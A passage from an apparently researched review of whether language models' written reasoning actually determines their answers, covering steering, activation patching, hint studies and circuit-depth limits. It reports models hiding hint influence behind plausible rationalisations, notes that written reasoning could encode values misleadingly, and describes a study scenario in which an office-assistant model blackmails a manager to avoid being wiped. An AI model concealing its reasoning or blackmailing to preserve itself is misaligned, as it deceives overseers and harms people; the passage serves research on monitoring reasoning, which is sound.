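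### Steering the early answer

Cox and colleagues did this by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction *w* to the model's activations as it writes. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and pushed it towards the wrong answer. For comparison, they also pushed it just as far in random directions at right angles to *w*. Pushing along *w* always changed more answers than the random pushes did, and usually far more. Large random pushes changed up to about half of the answers, as one would expect if they had reduced the model to guessing.

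Steering also changed the reasoning. One question asked whether it was plausible that Lionel Messi had shot a free throw. Without steering, the model gave a true premise and answered correctly, but with steering it wrote that Messi was a basketball player and called the sentence plausible. In another case, the steered model repeated from the clues that limes were the cheapest fruit, then judged that same statement implausible.

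Another language model sorted the reasoning given for a random sample of 200 wrong answers. It classed 47 as using false premises that supported the answer, like the one about Messi, 40 as using true premises that didn't support it, like the one about limes, and 108 as having both faults. It classed the other five as sound, which must have been mistakes, since the answers were wrong.

Cox and colleagues argue that in cases like the limes, the answer must have bypassed the reasoning, because the reasoning did not support it. The Messi case is harder to interpret, because the push may have changed the text, and the text may then have changed the answer. They also acknowledge that in both cases the push continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have acted on the answer directly rather than through a conclusion the model had already reached. One check would be to give the steered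 reasoning to an unsteered copy of the model. If the copy also called the sentence about Messi plausible, the text would be enough to produce the error.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found something similar in two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They studied whether a model decides to use an external tool, such as a weather service, rather than whether it answers correctly. Their probes predicted the decision before the first token of reasoning, with scores above 0.9. At the strongest settings, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the set of questions and the direction of steering. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only tool available was a volume control. Qwen3-4B explained that it could not play music. When steered, it still noted that the tool did not fit the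 request, but it set the volume to 100.

Esakkiraja and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B was harder to steer when it wrote no reasoning. On one set of questions, the strongest steering towards using a tool reversed 62% of decisions when the model wrote reasoning and 29% when it did not. This suggests that part of the effect passed through the reasoning, although reasoning also gives the steering many more tokens to act on, which could explain some of the difference.

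### Overwriting the activations of the reasoning

Steering starts from an early answer and asks whether it matters. Activation patching can test the reasoning itself, by replacing activations from one run of a model with activations from another. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes the standard procedure:

1. Run the model on an input that it answers correctly and save its activations.
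2. Run it on an altered input that makes it fail.
3. Repeat the second run, but replace the activations at one chosen place with those saved from the first.
4. Check whether the correct answer returns. If it does, the activations at that place carried information the model needed.

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, used patching to do damage rather than repair it. They ran a model on a question with reasoning and on the same question without it. Then they repeated the first run, replacing the activations at the reasoning tokens with activations from the second, and measured how far the log-probability of a fixed answer fell. As a control, they patched the same number of randomly chosen tokens from elsewhere in the prompt. Their score for the influence of the reasoning is

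influence = (reasoning drop − control drop) ÷ (reasoning drop + control drop)

with negative results counted as zero. They call 1 minus this figure the bypass score. If patching the reasoning lowers the log-probability by 3 and the control patch lowers it by 1, the influence is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5.

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues tested eight short problems on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model. The influence was zero for four of them, including both factual questions, and highest, at 0.56, for a logic problem that the model got wrong. For DialoGPT-large, an older chatbot model, the influence was zero on five of 20 school mathematics problems and above 0.5 on eight. They conclude that bypass is the dominant pattern.

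Their figures do not support such a strong conclusion. The control tokens come from the rest of the prompt, which includes the question. If patching the reasoning and patching the control tokens both lower the log-probability by 3, the influence is zero, even though patching the reasoning made the answer about 20 times less likely. A zero can therefore mean only that the reasoning mattered no more than other parts of the prompt. Averaging over the network's layers can also hide an effect. One arithmetic problem had an average influence of 0.08, but its influence reached the maximum of 1 in some groups of layers.

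Some of the tests did not use a model's own reasoning. On ten questions about common misconceptions, nearly every influence score was zero, but the prompt that was meant to contain reasoning had only the words "Let's think step by step" between the question and the answer. A comparison of 11 models on general-knowledge questions used prompts with facts and sub-questions supplied with the dataset. The mathematics results are more informative because those prompts contained full solutions. In those results, answers sometimes depended on the written reasoning and sometimes appeared to bypass it.

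### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Much of the evidence that written reasoning is unfaithful comes from prompts containing a misleading cue. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged the examples in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct option always had the same letter. As Barez and colleagues recount, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models justified the chosen option in their reasoning and never mentioned the pattern.

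Chen and colleagues (2025) tested newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by putting hints about the answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Both studies changed the question and let the model write its own reasoning. They show that something influenced the answer without being mentioned in the reasoning, but not that the reasoning had no effect on the answer. A hint can influence the answer through the reasoning even when the reasoning doesn't mention it, as happened with the Stanford professor's supposed opinion. The same could happen in an example from Barez and colleagues, where the model must find the perimeter of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, and the prompt includes the false hint that these add up to 32. The model might copy 32 into the last step of its working without saying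 where the number came from, and its answer could still depend on the written 32.

Zaman and Srivastava found that how much a hint affects the answer directly, and how much through the written reasoning, depends on the kind of hint. When they put the suggested answer in formatting code, most of its effect was generally direct. When they marked answers with black squares, more of the effect generally passed through the reasoning, even though the reasoning did not mention the squares. In Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, the text written in response to the formatting hint made the suggested answer less likely. The direct route that Barez and colleagues describe therefore exists for some hints, but counting how often models mention a hint can't show which route its effect took.

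Barez and colleagues also describe a case that includes the further evidence needed, an analysis of the network's internal workings. A prompt suggested that the answer to a trigonometry problem was 4, and the model wrote a derivation with invented arithmetic that ended in 4. The analysis traced the answer mainly to the hint, with little contribution from the written steps.

### Early answers that the reasoning can overturn

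A model may lean towards an answer before it starts writing and still change it because of what it writes. Cox and colleagues describe these early answers as "held defeasibly". On the anachronism questions, the clearest example, the probes predicted the models' answers almost perfectly, and removing the reasoning changed at most 14% of them, but misleading reasoning changed 52% to 78%. GPT-5 wrote the misleading versions by making small edits to each model's own reasoning, without stating the answer they implied.

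These models are therefore much more like Backup than Idle. They can answer without the text, but the text can often change their answer. The results on the social questions are closer to what Barez and colleagues describe, since misleading reasoning changed no more than 18% of answers in four of the five models.

Early leanings also shift in ordinary runs. In the experiments on tool use, the probe scores dropped at a point about 5% of the way through the reasoning and recovered by the end. The probes read the same decision before and after the reasoning more than 80% of the time. Some of the mismatches may be probe errors, but others may be decisions that changed during the reasoning.

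It is also unclear how far the results extend beyond small models and short yes-or-no questions. Cox and colleagues repeated their experiments on GPT-OSS-20B, a larger reasoning model. Probe scores were considerably lower on every task except anachronisms, and steering changed barely more answers than random pushes did, even on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models work out more of the answer in their written reasoning because training does more to make that text useful.

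Steering may have failed on GPT-OSS-20B simply because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their own steering experiments because they thought it needed a different technique. They steered two other reasoning models, so training a model to reason does not in itself prevent steering. The lower probe scores are better evidence for the suggestion, though they come from a single model.

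Cox and colleagues still expect reasoning models to settle on some answers early. A model that is already confident gains little by working out the answer again, and if its reasoning then goes wrong, it may do better to keep its first answer. This is the best reason to think the view might apply to more capable models, which can answer more questions directly. The view doesn't apply to problems that a model can't solve without writing something down. Experiments that remove steps from frontier models' reasoning can help show how common those problems are.

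## The view that reasoning controls the answer when the problem demands it

A model cannot solve some problems if it writes nothing down, because of how its network processes text. Nearly all language models are transformers, which process each token by passing numbers once up a stack of layers. A layer can use what the layer below computed for this token and earlier ones, but never what a higher layer computed, even for earlier tokens whose activations the model has stored. A result that first appears in the top layer can therefore reach the lower layers only if the model writes it as a token, which enters at the bottom of the stack on the next pass.

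*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) concludes that when a problem needs a long enough series of steps, some of the work has to go through the written reasoning. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word to a whiteboard before each reset. The person loses any result that isn't on the board.

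### Following a ball under five cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the cup in position 2. Someone swaps the cups in positions 2 and 4, then 4 and 5, then 1 and 5, then 1 and 3. The ball moves to 4, then 5, then 1, then 3. Nobody can tell whether the third swap moves the ball without knowing where the ball is after the second.

A model that tracks a ball through a series of swaps by writing the ball's positions as "4, 5, 1, 3" needs only the last number and the next swap to produce each new number. The work per token is therefore the same for four swaps as for four hundred. The text also controls the answer. If an experimenter changes the 5 to a 2 and lets the model continue from there, the last two swaps no longer move the ball, and the model should answer 2.

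Long problems do not always need many steps in a row. A network can add eight numbers in three rounds instead of seven by adding four pairs at once, then two pairs of totals, then the last two totals. It can also combine swaps in pairs, by working out the single rearrangement that two swaps amount to, so 128 swaps take seven rounds. But the number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, while the number of layers stays fixed. Other methods can add a list of any length in a fixed number of rounds. Nobody has found such a method for swaps among five cups, and complexity theorists generally believe that none exists.

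### What the theorems establish

The formal version of this argument treats one pass through a transformer as a circuit. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays fixed as the input gets longer. Their width can grow, within limits, and their gates can take a majority vote over many inputs. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that essentially all known results place transformers without written reasoning inside TC⁰. A larger class, NC¹, allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length, which is enough to solve the cups problem.

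Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that the computational power a transformer gains from writing intermediate tokens depends on how many it may write for an input of length *n*.

| Tokens written | What transformers can solve | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Following the ball, if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
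| About log *n* | Only problems in L, which need very little memory | Finding whether one-way links connect two points, if L ≠ NL |
| About *n* | Following the ball, and anything else that a machine with a fixed number of states can do | Problems whose memory needs grow faster than *n* |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly P, the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time | Everything outside P |

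The proof for about *n* tokens works by constructing a transformer that does what the model did with the cups. At each step, the transformer takes the state it last wrote, looks up the next input item, and writes the new state. For the last row, the transformer simulates a general-purpose computer by writing down each change to the computer's memory and reconstructing the current contents from those changes.

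These results assume that TC⁰ differs from NC¹ and that L differs from NL, the class that includes the problem about links. Both are standard conjectures that nobody has proved. The results also assume that the numbers inside the transformer have at most about log *n* digits. The recipes, but not the limits, need an idealised transformer, with a simplified form of attention (the operation that fetches information from earlier tokens) and a modified way of rescaling activations.

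Merrill and Sabharwal caution that a recipe does not show that a model can learn to use written steps effectively. The limits are more useful here because they apply no matter how a model is trained.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies the limits to trained models. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth can reach on it. If a model's reasoning is replaced with text that does not depend on what the reasoning said, accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling. A fixed number of passes cannot produce a working substitute for the reasoning either. So a model whose accuracy is above the ceiling cannot have settled all its answers before writing the reasoning, because one pass would then have been enough to reach that accuracy.

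Their main test is to combine a list of rearrangements of five objects into one, using the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, transformers without written reasoning can do only slightly better on long lists than guessing, which is right one time in 60, or 1.67%. He and colleagues trained small transformers to write the running result after each item, and these were right every time on lists of up to 128 items. When they replaced the reasoning, accuracy fell to between 1.48% and 1.88%. Transformers they trained to work without written reasoning could follow about the first 8 items with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

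They also gave the task to full-sized Qwen3 models, as a question about rotating an object. On problems with only four rotations, Qwen3-32B was right 62% of the time with written reasoning, while no model exceeded 3% without it. The theorems can't explain this failure, because they concern long lists. The models also did no better on two easier versions that a single pass could in principle solve at any length. One of these is equivalent to adding numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by 60. A model can therefore learn to do far less in one pass than is possible. This supports the view in practice, since models may need written steps on many problems that no theorem covers.

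### How much fits into one pass

The theorems apply as inputs grow without limit, so they can't be used to work out when a particular model must start writing out its reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used a measure called opaque serial depth, which counts the simple operations that have to happen one after another between one token and the next. They calculated that Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, performs at most 11,662 of these per token.

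Most of them go into adding up long rows of numbers inside each layer, so the figure does not mean that the model can take 11,662 steps of reasoning. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ *L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17)

Here *L* is the number of layers, *d* is how many numbers represent each token, and *S* is the length of the text in tokens. With 60 layers, 4,096 numbers per token and 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × (48 + 17 + 17), or 4,920. Doubling *d* adds only 240 to the depth, while doubling the number of layers doubles it. Depth has grown slowly in open models, and Sheffield and colleagues found no open model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000.

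Other designs would undermine the argument. Some experimental models feed their activations back in as input without turning them into words. A thousand such steps would multiply the depth by a thousand. A looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times per token, also increases depth. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may be looped, according to some reports. The company's chief scientist has said only that the depth of its current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous best models.

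### Computation and rationalisation

*Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (Li, Damianou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two roles that written reasoning can play. In reasoning as computation, the model uses the text to reach its answer, as with the cups. In reasoning as rationalisation, the text is a plausible post-hoc account that plays no part in producing the answer. The serial argument implies that a model must use its reasoning as computation when a correct answer takes more steps than one pass allows. In all other cases, the argument allows either role.

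Li and colleagues looked for a difference between hard and easy cases inside Qwen3-4B, which had to decide whether requests for music playlists were harmful. They inserted a flawed sentence near the middle of the model's reasoning and had the model regenerate the rest. They called a case hard if this changed the decision and easy if it didn't. At each step they also measured how closely the activations matched a direction that separates unsafe requests from safe ones. The flawed sentence shifted this measure for many steps in hard cases, but only briefly in easy ones.

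Li and colleagues defined "hard" problems by whether the reasoning affected the decision, and they acknowledge that this goes beyond difficulty in the usual sense. One of their hard cases was a request for classic rock tunes. The experiment therefore can't show that difficulty makes a model depend on its written reasoning. The lasting shift in activations is also not very surprising, since in the hard cases the model went on to write different sentences that led to a different decision.

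### When the values appear in multi-step arithmetic

Kudo and colleagues varied the number of steps directly. Their problems are short lists of equations with single-digit values, such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Three worked examples in the prompt showed the model how to set out its steps. For this problem, the model copies both equations, writes "B = 5", repeats the equation for A, substitutes to get "A = 1 + 5", and finishes with "A = 6". Most of the nine models, which had between 3 and 34 billion parameters, were right nearly every time.

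They trained a separate probe for each layer and text position to read each letter's value from the activations. The table gives the best probe accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B before and during the reasoning.

| Problem | Letter | Operations needed | Before the reasoning | During the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 | B | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| | A (the answer) | 1 | 35.8% | 100% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 5 | B | 1 | 47.7% | 100% |
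| | C (not needed) | 1 | 43.7% | 23.7% |
| | A (the answer) | 2 | 17.2% | 100% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2 | C | 1 | 50.6% | 100% |
| | B | 2 | 22.6% | 100% |
| | A (the answer) | 3 | 18.1% | 100% |

Before the reasoning began, the probes could reliably read only values that the question stated outright. They could read the result of a single operation about half the time, and up to 67% of the time in the largest Qwen model. Answers that took two or three operations were nearly unreadable. On one type of two-step problem, five of the nine models had the same score, 17.8%, which is probably the score for always predicting the most common digit. During the reasoning, each value became readable shortly before the model wrote it, except the unneeded C, which the model apparently never computed.

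A probe can miss a value that the network stores in a more complicated form, so Kudo and colleagues also used activation patching, replacing activations with ones from a run on a different problem. Patching the reasoning, especially near its end, often changed the answer to the other problem's answer, while patching the question had little effect. The 5 in "A = 1 + 5" depended on the activations at "B = 5", where the model had written the result, not those at "B = 2 + 3". So the model seems to have copied the result from its own text instead of calculating it again.

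The researchers conclude that the reasoning faithfully reflects the model's computation, at least on these problems. The results support a narrower conclusion about when the model calculates each value and where it later gets that value from. The patches replaced activations, which carry information besides the meaning of the words. And when the researchers patched the question, the written steps still pointed to the old answer. A model like Backup would follow the steps in that situation, even if it could have answered from the question alone.

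Qwen2.5-7B got 77.8% of the two-step problems right when the worked examples showed only final answers, and 99.5% when it wrote short steps such as "B = 5, A = 6". Most of these problems therefore did not require written reasoning, yet when the model was about to write its steps, there was little sign that it had already worked out the answer. This is good evidence that a model can depend on its reasoning in ordinary runs even when it could answer without it. It also means that the limits on what the model can compute in a single pass cannot explain why it used its written steps on those problems.

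### What the argument leaves open

A problem may require a model to write something down without requiring that the words mean what they appear to mean. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, each of which is calculated from all the earlier ones. A program could add 10 to each number when writing it down, giving 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and subtract 10 before using a number or reporting the last one. The program would need the written numbers, but anyone who took them at face value would be wrong about every one. It could also work out two numbers at a time and write only the second. The theorems in *Ceiling of a Task* likewise do not require the reasoning to be readable or faithful.

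Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that models should tend to use words as people do, because they first learn to predict text that people wrote. They also warn that much more training with rewards for correct answers could change how models use words, because it favours whatever text is useful. One way to check is to change a 5 to a 2 in the cups example. If the model then gives the answer that a person would reach from a 2, it is probably using the number in the ordinary way.

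The argument also doesn't apply to problems a model can answer directly, and that set grows as models improve. On MATH-500, a benchmark of competition problems, He and colleagues found that four open models still solved between 13% and 33% after their reasoning was removed, with the largest model solving the most. Extra layers and better training let a model do more in one pass, and a model may also remember an answer. On such problems, the reasoning might control the answer or have no effect on it, and the serial argument doesn't show which.

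When a model does better with reasoning than without, a weaker conclusion holds without any unproved conjecture. If the model is right on 99.5% of problems with written steps and 77.8% without, it gets at least 21.7% of them right only with the steps. In Kudo and colleagues' comparison, the worked examples changed too, so the steps may not account for the whole difference. He and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on MATH-500, changing only the reasoning, which they replaced with meaningless filler. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, so something about the original text mattered for at least that share of problems.

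On these problems, the effect is also unlikely to come only from a last line that states the answer. If the model could not get the answer from the question in one pass, the pass that first wrote the answer must have used something in the text before it, unless the model guessed correctly.

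## The view that interventions change what they measure

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments that alter a model's reasoning or activations and then check whether the answer changes. Kang and colleagues at Brown University argue that editing a written step can make a model stop using it. If so, the answer may stay the same even though the model relied on that step in the unedited run, which would make the result a false negative.

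### Editing a sum in progress

The researchers studied how OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B adds two three-digit numbers. The model may be able to do this without written steps, so it was unclear whether it would use them. They wrote out 256 additions in a single format based on how the model usually sets out its reasoning. For 123 + 456, the text splits 456 into 400 + 50 + 6 and continues "123 + 400 = 523, 523 + 50 = 573, 573 + 6 = 579". It then states the sum twice more, once as a conclusion and once in a reminder of what to output.

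The first experiment changed one number in the model's working and checked which number the model wrote next. For example, "123 + 400 = 523, 523 + 50 =" might become "123 + 400 = 523, 623 + 50 =". The model should then continue with 673 if it uses the edited number and 573 if it doesn't. Across five steps of the working, the model produced the number implied by the edit 39.3% of the time on average. This average is specific to the set-up, because with other prompts, or with a small DeepSeek model, most steps followed the edit almost always or almost never.

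One of the five steps only required copying the total, 579, into the sentence that states the sum. When the experimenters changed the total, the model copied the new number about half the time and wrote the original sum the other half. Kang and colleagues conclude that when the model wrote the original sum, it had reached its answer independently of the reasoning. That goes too far, because "573 + 6" was still in the text and the model could have added the numbers again.

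In the second experiment, the researchers made an edit and let the model write the rest. Two people labelled 60 of the continuations, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled all 3,072.

| What the model did after the edit | 60 labelled by hand | All 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| Openly corrected the error | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Carried the error through to a wrong answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Added an unneeded step that brought the working back to the right answer | 10.0% | 15.7% |
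| Carried the error through the working, then stated the right answer anyway | 13.3% | 6.0% |

In an example of the third kind, the problem was 252 + 175, but the edit made the model add 500 to 252. The model then subtracted 325, which gives the correct answer, 427. In an example of the fourth kind, the working ended in 601, but the next sentence correctly gave the sum as 901. In both cases the model seems to have got the answer from somewhere other than the working.

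Cases where the model openly corrects the altered step are harder to interpret. The model may have checked the step and found it wrong, or it may have already had the right answer and corrected the step because it didn't lead there. Kang and colleagues also point out that none of these continuations shows what the model would have done with the original text.

### Where the model looks after an edit

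Their explanation for the low figures involves the model's attention pattern, which records how much each token draws on each earlier one. If an edit changes the pattern, the model may draw less on the edited number than it would have drawn on the original. They tested this on the second addition in the working, "523 + 50" in the example above:

1. Run the model on 20 other additions, without edits, and record its attention patterns.
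2. Return to the 256 additions and change the number before "+ 50".
3. Run the model on the edited text, but force it to use one of the recorded patterns.
4. Check whether the next number is the one the edit implies.

With attention frozen in this way, the model wrote the implied number 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when attention was free to adjust. (The 73.3% matches the figure for open corrections by coincidence.) Freezing alone cannot explain the difference, because the model wrote the implied number only 14.7% of the time when attention was frozen to patterns recorded from edited runs.

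The frozen runs suggest that the model usually uses this number, and that the edit itself diverts attention from it. An experimenter who saw only the 21.1% result would probably conclude that the model rarely uses the number.

A further experiment changed activations instead of text. The researchers took the activations at the same number from a run on a different addition and inserted them into one layer at a time. The implied number was the more common result only when they did this in the middle layers, roughly 5 to 19. Kang and colleagues suggest that the early layers detect errors, so they miss changes made after them. But the inserted activations may carry information about the other addition as well as the number, which could push the model towards the implied result.

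The 73.3% applies to a single step and the number that follows it, not to the final answer. Freezing attention at the unedited pattern generally raised the rate at other steps too, but lowered it at the step that copies the sum.

### Self-repair and dormant pathways

Researchers who disable parts of a network have run into the same problem. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a seven-billion-parameter model as it completed 1,209 factual statements, such as which sport a named athlete plays. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the score of the model's preferred word.

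After a layer was removed, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Some late layers that normally lower the score of the preferred word also lowered it less. At the middle layers, these two responses together offset about 70% of the loss. So if a layer normally adds 10 points to the score, removing it might lower the score by only 3, and the experimenter would underestimate the layer's usual contribution.

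This is pre-emption, as with Suzy's and Billy's rocks. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) warned that a search that disables one component at a time will miss the backup, because the backup matters only when the main component is off. If two components are active and either alone is enough, the search will miss both. Mueller noted that nobody had yet demonstrated this second case in a large language model, where the effects of several components usually add up.

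Mueller also describes a hiker who sees a boulder rolling down the mountain and survives by ducking. The hiker ducked because of the boulder, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, a planted error can make the model write a correction that leads back to the answer it would have given anyway.

Interventions can also produce false positives by making a network use a pathway that is dormant in ordinary runs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network. For an input *x*, the network computes three internal numbers, (*x*, 0, *x*). It multiplies them by 0, 2 and 1 and adds the results, so its output is always *x*. Only the third number contributes to the output, since the first is multiplied by 0 and the second is always 0.

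Suppose the input is 3, and an experimenter patches in activations from a run on 5. The patch affects only one direction, which combines the first two numbers equally. The internal numbers change from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3), and the output becomes 0 × 4 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. Neither of the numbers the patch changed affects the output in ordinary runs, even though the patch appears to show where the network stores its input. Of these two numbers, only the first differed between the runs, and the patch spread that difference to the second.

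Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model had to complete sentences such as one in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to Mary. Patching a single direction in one layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching the whole layer, which includes that direction, increased it by 8%. The interpretation is still disputed. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) agrees with Makelov and colleagues that the network does not produce such an effect by itself, but mentions a reply by Wu and colleagues that the effect can still be meaningful.

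Editing the reasoning could give a false positive for a related reason. A model like Backup might answer from the question in ordinary runs and use the written reasoning only when the two conflict, so a changed answer does not show that the reasoning determined the answer before the edit.

### Whether models can tell that someone has edited their reasoning

If models often recognised tampering, the problem could affect almost any experiment that edits reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested four large open models on science, general-knowledge and competition mathematics questions. They altered half of the reasoning texts and asked the models which texts had been altered, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

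When the prompt did not warn the models that their reasoning might have been changed, they did no better than guessing at spotting changes. With a warning, they were usually only a little better, and often not significantly so. This was true even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the reasoning or replaced all of it with another model's. The models were about as good at spotting changes to another model's reasoning as to their own, which suggests that they were noticing oddities in the text rather than recognising their own style.

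Napa and colleagues then told the models what kind of change to look for and asked them to find it. On the general-knowledge questions, the models found a paraphrased or deleted sentence less than 10% of the time. They found an inserted sentence that was irrelevant to the problem between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time.

These results count against a broad version of the view, in which models detect that they are in an experiment and change their behaviour. They are more reassuring about paraphrases and deletions than about additions, because none of the edits was a wrong sum. A model can respond to "623" where it predicted "523" without inferring that someone tampered with the text, since people's own working contains slips and corrections. It may also adjust its attention without being able to report that anything was wrong. The researchers could not test leading proprietary models, because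 their developers do not let outsiders insert reasoning.

### The interventionist reply

On Woodward's account, the edit can be a good intervention even though it shifts attention. The edit changed the text, which changed the attention pattern, which changed the next number. Because the shift is an effect of the changed text, the edit can still meet conditions M1 to M4. If it does, 21.1% correctly measures how often this edit produces the number it implies.

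Similarly, opening a window in a room with a thermostat barely changes the temperature, because the heating comes on. That small change is the true effect of opening the window, but it doesn't show that the heating has no effect on the room on other days.

The problem may be the contrast the experimenters chose. The working contains the running total twice, in "= 523, 523 +", and in an ordinary run the two copies agree. Changing only one makes the text contradict itself. The next number may follow from the running total in coherent texts but not in contradictory ones. If so, the edit fell outside the range where the relation is invariant.

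If so, changing both copies to the same wrong number should restore the effect. Kang and colleagues ran this test and report it only in an appendix. They let the model's attention adjust throughout.

| What the experimenters changed | How often the next number was the implied one |
|---|---|
| First copy of the running total | 9.4% |
| Second copy | 21.1% |
| Second copy, and the addition that led to the total | 52.7% |
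| Both copies | 100% |

Given "123 + 400 = 623, 623 + 50 =", a model that behaves this way adds 50 to the incorrect 623 and writes 673. The model's final output fit the same pattern. It never changed when the experimenters altered only the last statement of the sum, but it matched the edit 99.2% of the time when they altered the last two.

So the test supports the reply, at least for this model and task. The model didn't avoid edited text in general, or even false text. The low figures measured the influence of one copy of a number, not of the number itself. An experimenter can avoid confusing the two by changing every copy, but in ordinary prose it may be hard to find every place where the reasoning repeats or implies a claim. The test also measured only the next number, and with room to write more, the model might have gone back and corrected both copies.

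The table also shows that when the copies disagreed, the model usually wrote the original number, whichever copy was wrong. It couldn't have identified the right copy from the copies alone, so it must have used another source. One was the preceding addition, since changing that as well raised the rate at which the model wrote the changed number from 21.1% to 52.7%. Kang and colleagues think the model also inferred the total from the question. In an ordinary run, all these sources agree, so the 100% figure can't show which of them the model used.

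### Freezing attention as a remedy

Freezing attention helps with that question because it keeps the attention pattern from an ordinary run while the number changes. This measures something closer to a direct effect than a total effect, since it deliberately blocks one of the paths by which an edit can influence the next number. The 73.3% estimates how much the number contributes under the usual attention pattern. It does not correct the 21.1%, which measures what happens when the number changes and attention is free to change with it.

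Combining attention patterns from other additions with the activations of an edited one may create a state that the model never reaches by itself, as happened in Makelov and colleagues' tiny network. The comparison with patterns from edited runs shows that the source of the pattern matters, but it can't rule out that possibility. At the first addition, imposing the patterns from edited runs made the model write seemingly random numbers, so freezing the patterns can itself damage the model's output.

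### Letting the model write the change

Having the model produce the edits is another way to keep them natural. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did this by resampling, which means returning to a point in the reasoning and letting the model continue from there many times. In their main scenario, the model is an office assistant that learns from emails that a manager is having an affair and will wipe it at 5 pm. Some models respond by blackmailing the manager.

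The researchers tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern or suggested an alternative. They wrote some of these sentences themselves and took others from different models, or from the same model's reasoning in other runs. Most of these insertions hardly changed the rate of blackmail. For comparison, the researchers sampled many possible next sentences from the model at the same point and kept those with the intended meaning. The sampled sentences had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail altogether.

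Resampling holds the question and all the earlier text fixed, so only the random choice of tokens determines which sentence comes next. That choice can affect the outcome only through the text, which makes resampling a clean experiment on the next sentence. However, sentences the model writes may also be more specific than handwritten ones. One sampled sentence dismissed as speculative an idea the model had just raised, whereas a typical handwritten one expressed general uncertainty. The larger effects of sampled sentences may therefore come partly from their more relevant content.

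Whether handwritten edits are weaker than resampled ones depends on the task. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5% of handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the text just after them, compared with 11.4% of resampled ones. On mathematics problems, which many experiments on written reasoning use, the figures were 9.2% for handwritten sentences and 32.3% for resampled ones. Resampling also can't test the effect of a mistake that the model would almost never make.

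Another problem is that the model may repeat a deleted idea a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled until the idea stopped reappearing, then compared outcomes with and without it. Statements about the model's own survival disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them had almost no effect on blackmail. Plans to use the affair as a threat had more influence.

The comparison is more prone to bias than the one for a single sentence because it selects runs by what happens later in them. A run that never mentions a threat again is likely to end without one, whatever the cause, so the comparison could exaggerate the effect of plans. This matters less for the statements about survival, where the measured effect was close to zero.

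In another experiment, they took reasoning that had been influenced by a hint but didn't mention it. Like Zaman and Srivastava, they gave this reasoning to the model with the original question, but they varied how many of its opening sentences they included. On 40 multiple-choice questions, the model chose the hinted wrong answer more often as it received more of these sentences, and the increase was usually gradual. The model did not immediately reject the text the way one might expect it to reject an obvious planted error. The researchers picked texts that had led to the hinted answer, so the experiment shows that such reasoning can steer a model but doesn't measure how often it does.

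### Removing a step from the weights

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, object to editing text for a different reason. When an experimenter deletes a fact from the reasoning, the model may still know it. They therefore tried to remove the fact from the model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that stay the same from one question to the next:

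1. Have the model answer a multiple-choice question directly and with written reasoning, and keep the question if the answers agree.
2. Choose one sentence of the reasoning and retrain part of the network to make its nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers less probable.
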